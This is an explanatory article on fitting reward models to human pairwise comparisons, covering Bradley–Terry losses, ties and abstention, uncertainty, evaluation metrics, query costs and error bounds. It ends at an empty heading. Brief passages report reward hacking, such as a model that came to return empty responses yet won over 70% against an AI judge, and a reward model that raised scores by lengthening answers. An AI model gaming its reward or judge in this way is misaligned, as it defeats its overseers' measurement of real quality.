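# Learning Reward Models from Human Preferences with Few Queries or an Option to Abstain

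## How a reward model is learned from comparisons

A reward model is a learned function that scores a behaviour, such as a robot's movement or a chatbot's answer to a question. Researchers fit it to annotators' judgements so that preferred behaviours get higher scores. The annotators are usually people, though a simulated teacher or another AI model can do the same job, and every judgement takes time or money. Reward models are the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that ChatGPT made widely known.

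Researchers learn rewards from human judgments because the alternatives, writing a reward function by hand or demonstrating the task, often fail. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and a system learns by trial and error to maximize it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, a task for which it is unclear how to write a suitable reward function. A rough approximation tends to produce systems that score well on the function but do the task badly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists several problems with demonstrations. Someone has to be able to give a good one, the learner struggles to outdo its demonstrator, and people often don't demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. Judging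 attempts takes less skill, since a person who could never steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still see which of two attempts came closer.

Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to judge in full. Christiano and colleagues therefore had people judge a small sample of the behaviour, fitted a reward model to those judgements, and used the model to score the rest. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that researchers can also test the reward model separately from whatever they later train with it.

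### What the scores are for

Engineers use the finished scores in two main ways. They can train a policy (the system that chooses the actions or writes the answers) to produce outputs that score highly. Or they can leave the policy unchanged and use the scores to choose among its outputs. For example, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Lambert (2025) calls this best-of-N sampling in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He also describes a hybrid, rejection sampling, in which engineers generate 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt and then train the language model further on the best ones.

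Either way, the process selects for high scores, so it also selects for answers that the reward model overrates. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual precaution in training, a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as. The penalty limits the damage a poor reward model can do, but improving the reward model itself requires more or better judgements.

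### Why people compare instead of scoring

Most researchers collect judgements by asking annotators which of two items is better. Each such question is called a query. Researchers prefer comparisons to marks out of five because people use scales differently. One annotator's 4 is another's 3, so an average of their marks mixes the quality of the items with the habits of the annotators. Christiano and colleagues said they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent in them than in absolute scores.

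*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that experts agreed more when they compared paintings in pairs than when they rated them. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, judged 150 Chinese paintings on five dimensions such as brush technique and composition. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 and also compared the same paintings in pairs. Agreement among the experts, measured by Kendall's W (0 for unrelated rankings, 1 for identical ones), was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. It was higher with comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and dimension.

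The experts also made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings (45,900 against 3,750), yet the comparisons covered only half of the possible pairs. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons keep their advantage when both formats get the same number of judgements, so the extra data doesn't fully explain it. Fifty paintings need 50 ratings from each expert, but they form 1,225 pairs. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so anyone using comparisons on a limited budget has to leave most pairs out.

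### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To get from comparisons to scores, researchers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If items A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the model puts the chance that an annotator prefers A at

P = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

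The right-hand form is the logistic function of the reward gap. A gap of 0.2 gives a 55% chance that the annotator picks the better item, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who wins. For video clips of a robot, Christiano and colleagues add up the rewards at each moment to get the clip's reward. For language models, the reward model scores a prompt and an answer together, and is typically itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number.

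The formula uses only the gap between the two answers' rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, and comparisons can never reveal where zero is. Liu and colleagues show this in the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Fitting the model is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features, and any feature the answers share drops out. With language models, annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the data determine how those answers rank against each other, but not whether a good poem deserves a higher score than a good piece of code. Zhao and colleagues ran into the same limit with their paintings, and used the ratings on which the experts agreed most closely to put the rankings on a common scale.

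Fitting means searching for the reward function that makes the recorded answers most likely. In practice a computer minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single query is

loss = −[μ(A) log P + μ(B) log(1 − P)].

Here μ(A) and μ(B) are the weights on the two items from the annotator's answer, and they add up to 1. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log P, which is smaller the higher the chance the model gave A. The total loss is the sum over all queries.

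### The answers an annotator may give

Christiano and colleagues allowed four answers: the left clip, the right clip, "tie" and "can't tell". Choosing a clip puts all the weight on it, and a tie puts half on each. A pair marked "can't tell" never enters the database, so it adds nothing to the loss. The table shows the loss from one query, given how far the reward model currently scores A above B (left column).

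| Reward gap, A over B | Chance of preferring A | Loss if the annotator picks A | Loss if the annotator picks B | Loss if the annotator says "tie" | Loss if the annotator says "can't tell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | none |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.81 | none |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 | 2.02 | none |

The loss for a tie is lowest when the model scores the two items equally and grows as the scores move apart. Ties do carry information about the reward, since training on them pulls the two scores together. But the loss for a tie is the average of the losses for the two opposite choices, so the reward model learns the same thing from one annotator who finds two answers equally good as from two annotators who disagree, if each of their choices gets half weight. The plain Bradley–Terry formula has no probability for a tie, though extended versions do, and averaging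 the two losses is a way around that.

Contractors were instructed to press "tie" if the clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. In a task where a pendulum should point upwards, they were told to expect many ties in which the pendulum had fallen over, and many "can't tells" in which it was off the side of the screen. For the game tasks, they were also told to keep "can't tell" to a minimum, presumably because it takes up an annotator's time and produces no data.

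The 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues also assumes that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time. Under the plain formula, the predicted chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, so a single mistake on an obvious pair produces a very large loss. With the adjustment, the predicted chance of any choice stays between 5% and 95%, which limits the loss from one careless answer to about 3.

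Later work on language models often drops the middle answers. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the centre, but also an eight-point scale from early work on chatbots, which has no midpoint. Researchers then commonly reduce each answer to a winner and a loser, whatever the strength of the preference. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), datasets of human preferences rarely include an option to declare indifference, because such answers seem uninformative. The table suggests otherwise, and Christiano and colleagues remark that ties from their simulated teacher were quite informative as long as they weren't too common. Some pipelines remove ties even after collecting several opinions. The method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the true preference behind conflicting answers and discards every pair it estimates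 to be a tie, since the next training step needs a strict winner.

### Model uncertainty and answer noise

One source of uncertainty in a reward model's prediction of an annotator's answer is answer noise, the randomness that would remain even if the reward function were known exactly. In the 2026 study *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

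Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the reward function itself, and more data would reduce it. Suppose annotators have compared thousands of cooking tips but no legal advice. The reward model will still score two pieces of legal advice, but many reward functions fit the cooking data equally well and rank the legal answers differently. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) simulates answer noise by reversing labels, and model uncertainty by using samples from outside the training distribution. The technical literature calls answer noise aleatoric uncertainty and model uncertainty epistemic uncertainty.

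A single prediction can't tell them apart. A common remedy is an ensemble, a set of reward models that researchers fit separately, for instance to different resamplings of the same answers. Take two pairs, for both of which the ensemble predicts on average a 50% chance that A wins. For one pair every member gives 50%. For the other, half of the members give 2% and half give 98%. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward uncertainty, sets out the standard decomposition:

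total variance of the answer = variance of the predicted chance across reward models + average variance of the answer within each reward model.

The total is 0.25 for both pairs. Where the ensemble members agree on 50%, all of it is answer noise, and an annotator's answer would be close to random. Where they split, about 0.23 is model uncertainty and 0.02 is noise, so one answer would be strong evidence against half of the ensemble. A learner that queries every pair with a prediction near 50% will waste some of its queries on pairs where the answer is mostly noise.

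The line between the two kinds depends on the assumptions, however. *RewardUQ* follows the common view that each item has one fixed reward and that all the noise comes from the act of choosing. Other researchers add noise to the reward itself, which moves the predicted probabilities closer to 50%. Liu and colleagues describe models that account for differences between annotators by multiplying the reward gap by a reliability factor for each person. With a gap of 1, an annotator with a factor of 1 has the usual 73% chance of choosing the higher-reward item, while one with a factor of 0.2 has only a 55% chance. If two groups of annotators have different tastes, a model with a single reward function can only treat their disagreement as noise, but a model that takes into account who is answering could learn some of it.

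### Three things called abstention

Researchers use "abstain" for three different events, and they save or cost different things.

Annotator abstention happens during data collection, when an annotator sees a pair but gives no preference because the items can't be compared or the answer is unknown. The query still uses some of the budget. The recording rule determines what the learner gets from it, and under the 2017 convention the learner gets nothing. A tie differs from an abstention because an annotator who answers "equal" has made a judgement.

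A withheld query also occurs during data collection, when the learner already predicts the answer confidently and so does not show the pair to an annotator. The 2017 system did something similar. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it showed to people, and showed only those on which its ensemble of three reward models disagreed most. The risk is that the learner is confident but wrong, and skips the query that would have corrected it.

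In deferral, a trained reward model declines to judge a pair of answers and passes it to a person or a more expensive model. *RewardUQ* offers a test that could be used to decide when to defer. The test gives each answer a range of plausible rewards and counts the prediction as confident only if the two ranges don't overlap. With scores of 2.0 and 1.2, each give or take 0.5, the ranges are 1.5 to 2.5 and 0.7 to 1.7. These overlap, so the model would defer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the same caution for AI systems that act. In its example, a network-management model that is unsure whether the operator would approve a route change should explain the change and ask for confirmation. Deferral doesn't change the number of training queries, and it adds work whenever the model is in use.

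Higher confidence therefore makes withholding more likely and deferral less likely. A confident model does not consult a human in either case, but during training this means that it collects no label, while in use its own verdict stands.

Human comparisons have become more expensive. Christiano and colleagues needed about five hours of labour for 5,000 comparisons of clips lasting a second or two. They priced this at roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent per comparison. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human comparison of language-model answers costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. The central question is how much accuracy each query adds at these prices, and whether the cost of that accuracy changes when annotators may abstain, learners withhold queries, or finished models defer.

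## How accuracy is measured against query cost

There is no standard measure of accuracy or standard definition of query cost. Researchers have to choose both, and either choice can change which method ranks first.

### Agreement with annotators

The simplest measure is held-out pairwise accuracy. Researchers set some answered pairs aside before training, then count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the item the annotator preferred. Random guessing gets 50%, and the ceiling is below 100% because people contradict themselves. In the retest study mentioned above, people repeated even their strongest preferences only 73.9% of the time. If every answer is an independent draw with the same odds, they gave their usual answer about 85% of the time, which is the highest accuracy even a perfect reward model could reach.

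A reward model's accuracy on a test set holds only for pairs like those in the test set. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that training a policy on a reward function changes the behaviour the function has to score, and the function may be wrong about the new behaviour. Accuracy also counts every error equally, whether the model swaps two nearly identical answers or ranks a terrible one first. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested versions of accuracy that account for how much an error harms later training, and these better predicted which reward model would improve a language model most. The study also measured the share of the best available improvement that developers lose by picking the most accurate reward model. If the best reward model raises true quality by 2.0 points and the most accurate one raises it by 1.5, the loss is 25%.

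A reward model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often annotators make each choice. Among pairs where it gives A a 90% chance, annotators should choose A about 90% of the time. If they choose it 75% of the time, the model is overconfident by 15 points. Doubling every score leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged but makes a well-calibrated model overconfident, since it turns a predicted 73% chance into 88%. A model that gives 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated if the order of the items is random, but it gives no information about which item annotators prefer. Some researchers therefore report the log-likelihood of held-out answers (the training loss with its sign reversed), which depends on both accuracy and calibration. Calibration matters most when a learner withholds queries or a finished model defers, because both decisions depend on confidence. Risk–coverage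 curves test decisions to defer by plotting the model's error rate against the share of pairs it judges.

### Distance from the true reward

In simulations, researchers know the true reward function and can compare the learned one with it directly. However, the numerical difference between the two is a poor measure of accuracy. Skalse and colleagues note that multiplying a reward function by a large constant moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A reward function with values near zero is numerically close to its negative, yet the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

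When both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, a common choice is cosine alignment:

cosine = (w · w*) / (|w| |w*|),

where w holds the learned weights and w* the true ones. It is 1 when the weights point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, whatever their size. But different weights can produce the same judgements. Suppose the true reward depends on an answer's length in words and the learned reward on its length in characters. The cosine is 0, yet the two rewards rank almost all answers identically. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, warn that comparisons of parameters correlate poorly with differences in what the reward functions do.

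For tasks with many steps, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. EPIC compares reward functions after removing differences in scale and potential shaping, which cannot affect the best policy. Potential shaping adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any score attached to states and γ is a discount factor just below 1. It leaves the best policy unchanged because a robot that earns a bonus for approaching a door, for example, would lose it by backing away.

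The calculation has two steps. Researchers first replace each reward function R with a standard form,

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where a is the action taken and the average runs over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. The added terms cancel any shaping. They then compute the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen sample of transitions, and convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Perfect correlation gives 0, no correlation gives 0.71 and exact opposites give 1.

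Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the return lost by optimizing the learned reward instead of the true one. The limit is

regret ≤ 16K × size of the true reward × EPIC distance / (1 − γ),

where K is large if the best policies often visit transitions that are rare in the sample. This is a loose guarantee. Even with K at its minimum of 1, a distance above 1/16 allows a loss bigger than the whole return from earning a typical reward at every step. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives no limit at all on worst-case regret as they define it, which covers all pairs of policies and not only the best ones. Their own family of distances bounds that regret from above and below, but needs a model of how the environment responds to actions.

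EPIC combines states and actions at random, so some of the transitions it uses are impossible, such as a robot jumping across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards are inaccurate on these transitions because these transitions are far from the training data. With real people, there is also no known true reward to compare against. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing against a reward model trained on a much larger set of human answers instead.

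### Testing what the reward model selects or trains

Another approach is to use the reward model and judge the result. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark with simulated teachers, train a policy on the learned reward and report

normalized return = average true return with the learned reward / average true return with the true reward.

Suppose a policy trained on the true reward earns 1,000 points, one trained on the learned reward earns 800 and a random policy earns 200. The learned-reward policy's normalized return is 0.8, but the random policy already gets 0.2. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) correct for this in *Reward Learning with Trees* by dividing the learned-reward policy's shortfall (200) by the gap between the true-reward policy and the random one (800), which gives a regret ratio of 0.25. Some of their ratios were negative, meaning agents did better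 with the learned reward than with the true one, possibly because the learned reward was easier to learn from.

Gleave and colleagues describe two ways such tests mislead. A good reward model gets a bad result if training fails, and a bad reward model can get a good result. For example, suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the model ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent goes to A and appears to perform perfectly. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst option.

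For language models, a test that takes fewer resources uses best-of-N selection and a gold reward, a known reward function or large reward model that stands in for true preferences. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used a language model to generate up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, then scored each reward model's top pick with the gold model. It plotted the results against log N − (N − 1)/N, which measures how far selection moves the output from the language model's usual answers and runs from 0 at N = 1 to about 5 at N = 405. Of the three reward models plotted, the standard Bradley–Terry model gave its own selections the highest scores, but those selections received the lowest scores from the gold model. Liu and colleagues warn that a larger N can make this mismatch worse.

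Best-of-N can only choose among answers that the language model already writes, while training can push the model towards new ones. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), the Bradley–Terry model and two alternatives did about equally well under best-of-N, but when the researchers used them for training with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), the gold reward for both alternatives soon fell. *RewardBench 2* (2025), an accuracy benchmark for reward models, similarly reports that its scores are a good guide to best-of-N results, but that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for good results from PPO training. The gold model has flaws too, and a learned reward model that shares them will look better than it is.

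Win rate is the share of prompts for which a judge, usually another AI model, prefers the new system's answer to a reference system's answer. It can be measured without a true reward, but it depends heavily on the judge. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recorded a win rate above 70% for a model that had come to return only empty responses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model with a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily lead to a better score on ArenaHard, a benchmark that relies on an AI judge. The paper's smallest reward model, with 7 billion parameters, tended to raise rewards by making answers longer.

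### Why two measures can rank methods differently

Pairwise accuracy is an average over the test pairs, but a trained policy depends mostly on the behaviours with the highest scores. For example, one reward model might misrank 10% of pairs, all of them near-ties, while another misranks only 5% but gives its top score to a rare and harmful behaviour. The second model is more accurate, but training a policy on it will favour the harmful behaviour.

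Bewley and colleagues compared neural networks with decision trees as reward models in three simulated aircraft tasks, using 1,000 simulated preferences per run and ten runs per setting. Two measures of accuracy disagreed in the tasks of following another jet and landing. Trees matched the direction of more preferences than networks did, but networks had lower median regret ratios (0.000 against 0.120 for following, and 0.014 against 0.050 for landing). The disagreement may be partly because the researchers measured agreement on the collected preferences, which the trees had been built to fit, and not on held-out ones.

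The choice of measure also affects which acquisition rule (the rule for picking the next query) looks best. Ellis and colleagues designed one rule to improve log-likelihood and another to improve the match between two rewards' rankings of behaviours. Across 50 randomly generated true rewards in a synthetic task, each rule did best on its own measure, and both beat the usual rule, which is designed to estimate every parameter. With comments from Reddit, however, the log-likelihood rule ended up ahead on both measures, though it did not lead on the ranking measure when there were few queries.

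### Setting accuracy against the number of labels

A learning curve shows how accuracy changes with the number of labels. The table gives two invented curves for a reward model, one for training on randomly chosen queries and the other for training on queries chosen by an acquisition rule.

| Labels | Accuracy, random queries | Accuracy, chosen queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 56% |
| 150 | 63% | 60% |
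| 200 | 65% | 65% |
| 300 | 68% | 70% |
| 400 | 70% | 74% |
| 800 | 74% | 75% |
| 1,600 | 76% | 76% |

One common summary is the number of labels needed to reach a target accuracy. To reach 74%, the acquisition rule needs 400 labels and random selection needs 800, a saving of 50%. The saving is 25% at a target of 70% and zero at 65% or 76%. At 60%, the rule needs 50% more labels than random selection. These figures all come from the same two curves, so a claimed saving means little without the target and a reason for choosing it.

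The baseline matters just as much. If the pool holds 1,600 pairs, a researcher could report that the rule gets within two points of full accuracy with 75% fewer labels than labelling the whole pool, even though random selection gets there with 50% fewer. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, a review of similar methods for labelling wildlife recordings and photos, found an average saving of 64% in the seven studies that included a random baseline. They warn that when a pool contains many near-duplicates, a small share of the labels may be enough however they are chosen. *Adaptive Active Learning for Regression via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets its targets at 70% and 80% of the possible improvement. It reports a median saving of about 4% for one of its methods relative to another active method, so this figure can't be compared with savings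 over random selection.

Researchers can instead report accuracy at a fixed budget, as Lee and colleagues do for several budgets. This suits someone who has money for 400 labels, but the result again depends on the budget. In the invented curves, the rule is four points behind at 100 labels and four points ahead at 400. Real results also vary with the budget. In *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), the choice of rule mattered most at medium budgets on one dataset, while on another a leading rule and random selection performed almost equally at larger budgets.

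The area under the learning curve combines all budgets in one number. *Learning active learning at the crossroads?* (2020) calls it the de facto standard, though not a "perfect metric". Dividing the area by the range of labels gives the average accuracy over that range. From 100 to 1,600 labels, the average is 72.4% for random queries and about 73.5% for chosen ones. If the experiment had stopped at 200 labels, random queries would have had the higher average, at 62.8% compared with 60.3%.

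### What counts as cost

All of these summaries measure query cost by the number of labels, but annotators also spend time on queries that produce no label. Suppose annotators see 1,000 queries and skip 30% of them, taking 5 seconds to answer a query and 3 seconds to skip one. They spend 700 × 5 + 300 × 3 = 4,400 seconds to produce 700 labels, or about 6.3 seconds per label. Counting only the time spent on answers would give 3,500 seconds, or 5 seconds per label.

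This matters because acquisition rules tend to pick hard pairs. McEwen and colleagues note that the samples a model finds most uncertain are often the hardest to annotate, and that annotators sometimes have to skip them. A rule that gets the most information from each label may therefore also make each label more expensive. Suppose the 30% skip rate comes from an acquisition rule, and annotators skip only 5% of random queries. The number of queries and labels that random selection gets in the comparison then depends on what the researcher holds equal.

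| Held equal | Acquisition rule | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Answers received | 700 labels, 4,400 seconds | 700 labels, about 3,610 seconds |
| Queries shown | 700 labels, 4,400 seconds | 950 labels, 4,900 seconds |
| Annotator time | 700 labels, 4,400 seconds | about 853 labels, 4,400 seconds |

For the same labeling time, 700 chosen labels must be as useful as 853 random ones for the rule to match random selection. The gap would be wider if hard pairs also took longer to answer, as they probably do.

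Computing adds to the cost of queries. An acquisition rule needs a pool of candidates, so a language model may have to write many answers that no annotator sees, and the learner has to score them. Withholding a query saves annotator time but not the computing used to generate and score the pair. Oh and colleagues found that one cycle of selecting queries and updating the model took 8.95 seconds with random selection and 180.93 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long. They conclude that this overhead is hard to justify, but their labels came from AI judges. At an assumed price of $3 per hour for the processor, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents. That is more than the price of a dozen AI labels, but much less than one human comparison at Lambert's estimate of $1 or more. Overhead that would be prohibitive with AI annotators can therefore be trivial with experts, unless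 the experts are paid while they wait for the computation.

Asking more queries per cycle spreads this overhead. According to *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (2023), smaller batches take more computing but let the learner choose each query with more up-to-date knowledge, which may reduce the number of labels it needs.

### What a fair comparison needs

Every comparison needs a random baseline with the same query budget, because acquisition rules sometimes do worse than random selection. The baseline should also use the same reward model, or a gain from the model may be credited to the rule. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares each active method with a version that picks queries at random. When crowd workers answered the queries instead of a simulation, no active version beat its random counterpart. The paper's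 own method was designed for a single annotator, which may be part of the reason.

One run of each method is not enough. McEwen and colleagues cite studies that used the same dataset and settings but reported results for random selection that differed by up to 13%, which is more than many claimed improvements. Lee and colleagues use ten runs and report the average of the middle half of the results, so that one outlier can't decide the outcome. *Towards Comparable Active Learning* (2023) recommends separate random seeds for the acquisition rule, the division of the data and the model's starting values, so that researchers can change the rule while keeping everything else the same.

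The test set must not be chosen by the acquisition rule. Suppose a reward model is right on 90% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones, and 80% of all pairs are easy. Its true accuracy is 83%, but on a test set drawn by a rule that picks hard pairs 80% of the time, its measured accuracy would be 62%. Statistical corrections exist if each pair's chance of selection is known, but McEwen and colleagues consider them fragile because many rules take the top-scoring items. They recommend a separate random sample, with its labels counted as part of the labeling budget, though these can be a large share of a small budget. A test set of 500 pairs measures an accuracy of 75% only to within about four percentage points, which is as large as the biggest lead in the invented curves.

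Researchers also need to state whether skips count toward the query budget. One of the simulated teachers in B-Pref skips pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour. The published procedure queries a fixed number of pairs in each session, which suggests that a skip uses up a query, but Lee and colleagues don't say so. With a skip rate of 30%, a budget of 1,000 queries would yield 700 labels if skips count and 1,000 if they don't.

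## Theory of how error grows as comparisons become fewer

In the simplest case, statisticians can calculate how fast a reward model's errors shrink as comparisons are added. This case assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r = w · φ, where φ lists an answer's features and w their weights. It also assumes that annotators choose with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model, and that the researcher fixes all the queries in advance, so no query depends on annotators' earlier choices. The next section covers adaptive rules.

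### How much one comparison reveals

Let x = φ(A) − φ(B) be the difference between two answers' features. The reward gap is w · x, and the chance p of preferring A is the logistic function of that gap. Write y = 1 if the annotator picks A and y = 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the choice is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the weights works out to (y − p)x. Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an observation reveals about unknown parameters, is the variance of this slope. Since y is a coin flip with chance p, its variance is p(1 − p), which gives

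information = p(1 − p) x xᵀ.

The outer product x xᵀ is a matrix containing the product of the differences for every pair of features. If the answers have the same value for a feature, that feature's row and column are zero.

Liu and colleagues note that a comparison is most informative when the features differ a lot and the outcome is still uncertain. These conditions conflict. Suppose two answers differ only in length, and the true reward rises by 1 for every 100 extra words. A difference of 10 words makes the choice almost even but gives only 0.0025 units of information about the weight on length. The information rises to 0.20 at 100 words and peaks at 0.44 at about 240 words, where the annotator picks the better answer 92% of the time. It falls to 0.09 at 600 words, because almost everyone picks the longer answer.

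### The square-root rate

Information adds up over independent answers, and with many answers the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches the inverse of the total. If n annotators compare the same pair and only its reward gap is unknown, then

standard error of the gap = 1 / √(n p(1 − p)).

| True gap | Standard error | With 100 queries | With 400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/√n | 0.20 | 0.10 |
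| 1 | 2.3/√n | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 7.5/√n | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Halving the error takes four times as many queries. Measuring a gap of 4 as precisely as a gap of 0 takes about 14 times as many, because only about two annotators in 100 will pick the worse item, and the size of the gap has to be inferred from those two. With 100 annotators, there is a 16% chance that none will pick the worse item. The maximum-likelihood estimate is then infinite, and the formula no longer applies.

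Getting the order right takes less precision when the gap is large, though. A gap of 4 is more than five standard errors from zero after 100 queries, so the order is clear. With a gap of 0.2, there is still about one chance in six of getting the order wrong after 100 queries.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a version for many features and any number of queries. With probability at least 1 − δ,

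typical error in the gaps ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n)],

where d is the number of features and C is a constant. The typical error is the root mean square over the pairs that annotators actually compared. (The full result adds a regularization term for cases where the queries leave some weights undetermined.) Doubling the number of features therefore roughly doubles the number of queries needed for the same guarantee.

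The factor γ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest gap the assumptions allow. Its inverse is 4 for a gap of 0, 57 for a gap of 4 and about 3,000 for a gap of 8, so the guarantee weakens exponentially as the range of rewards grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) cites this dependence as one reason to measure errors in pairwise win rates rather than rewards. Increasing the gap from 4 to 5 barely changes the win rate, which is already 98%.

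Zhu and colleagues leave C unspecified, so their result gives a rate but no number of queries. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a bound with no unspecified constant, for a learner that chooses among N candidate reward functions, one of them correct. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error of the learner's predicted probabilities on the compared pairs is at most log(N/δ)/n after n queries. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, the root-mean-square error is at most 13 percentage points after 1,000 queries and 6.5 points after 4,000, which is the same square-root rate.

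### Coverage and pessimism

All these limits apply to pairs like the ones annotators compared, but a policy trained on the reward model may choose options unlike those. Zhu and colleagues built a small example in which such a policy chooses badly no matter how many queries there are. The table uses invented names for the example's two relevant features.

| Answer | Invents a source | Gives an example | True reward |
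|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1.0 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

All but one of the queries compare Answers 1 and 2, so they give a very precise estimate of the value of an example. The other query compares Answers 2 and 3, and the annotator has a 27% chance of picking the worse one, Answer 2. If that happens, the maximum-likelihood estimate gives invented sources a positive weight. The policy then picks Answer 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 compared with Answer 4. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 for any number of queries.

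Their remedy is a pessimistic learner, which keeps every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data and scores each policy by the lowest reward any of them gives it, relative to a reference answer. Suppose the reference is Answer 3. The plausible range for the weight on invented sources stays wide because it rests on one annotator's choice, so Answers 1 and 2 get low scores. Answer 4 differs from Answer 3 only in giving an example, and the learner has estimated the value of an example accurately. The pessimistic policy's loss therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

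The general guarantee multiplies the error bound by a coverage factor,

√(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u),

where u is the difference between the average features of the best policy's answers and those of the reference, and Σ is the average of x xᵀ over the queries. Suppose the best policy differs from the reference by one unit of a single feature, and only 1% of queries vary that feature, also by one unit. The factor is then 10, and it takes 100 times as many queries to make up for it. Zhu and colleagues also proved that in the worst case no method can beat this combination of coverage and √(d/n) by more than a constant factor.

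Pessimism only requires the queries to cover what the best policy does, while the plain estimate is reliable only if they also cover every bad answer it might overrate. The four-answer example is extreme because the crucial pair gets one query even if the total is a million. If a fixed share of the queries went to that pair, the plain estimate would eventually be right too, but when there are few queries, a rare feature may well appear in only one or two of them.

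Nobody can compute the pessimistic estimate exactly for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty on policy drift has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover. Liu and colleagues describe a more direct approximation, which subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from each reward. Researchers disagree about how much explicit pessimism adds, and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* argues for using the plain estimate.

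Coverage also matters with real data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on prompts from one of the four, UltraFeedback. They measured coverage with a quantity they call connectivity, which is low if two reward functions can agree on the training pairs and still differ widely on the test answers.

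| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Accuracy varied by eight points across datasets with the same number of comparisons. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. Connectivity doesn't fully explain the variation, since SHP had the highest connectivity but ranked second in accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead to its larger reward gaps.

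### From reward error to misranked pairs

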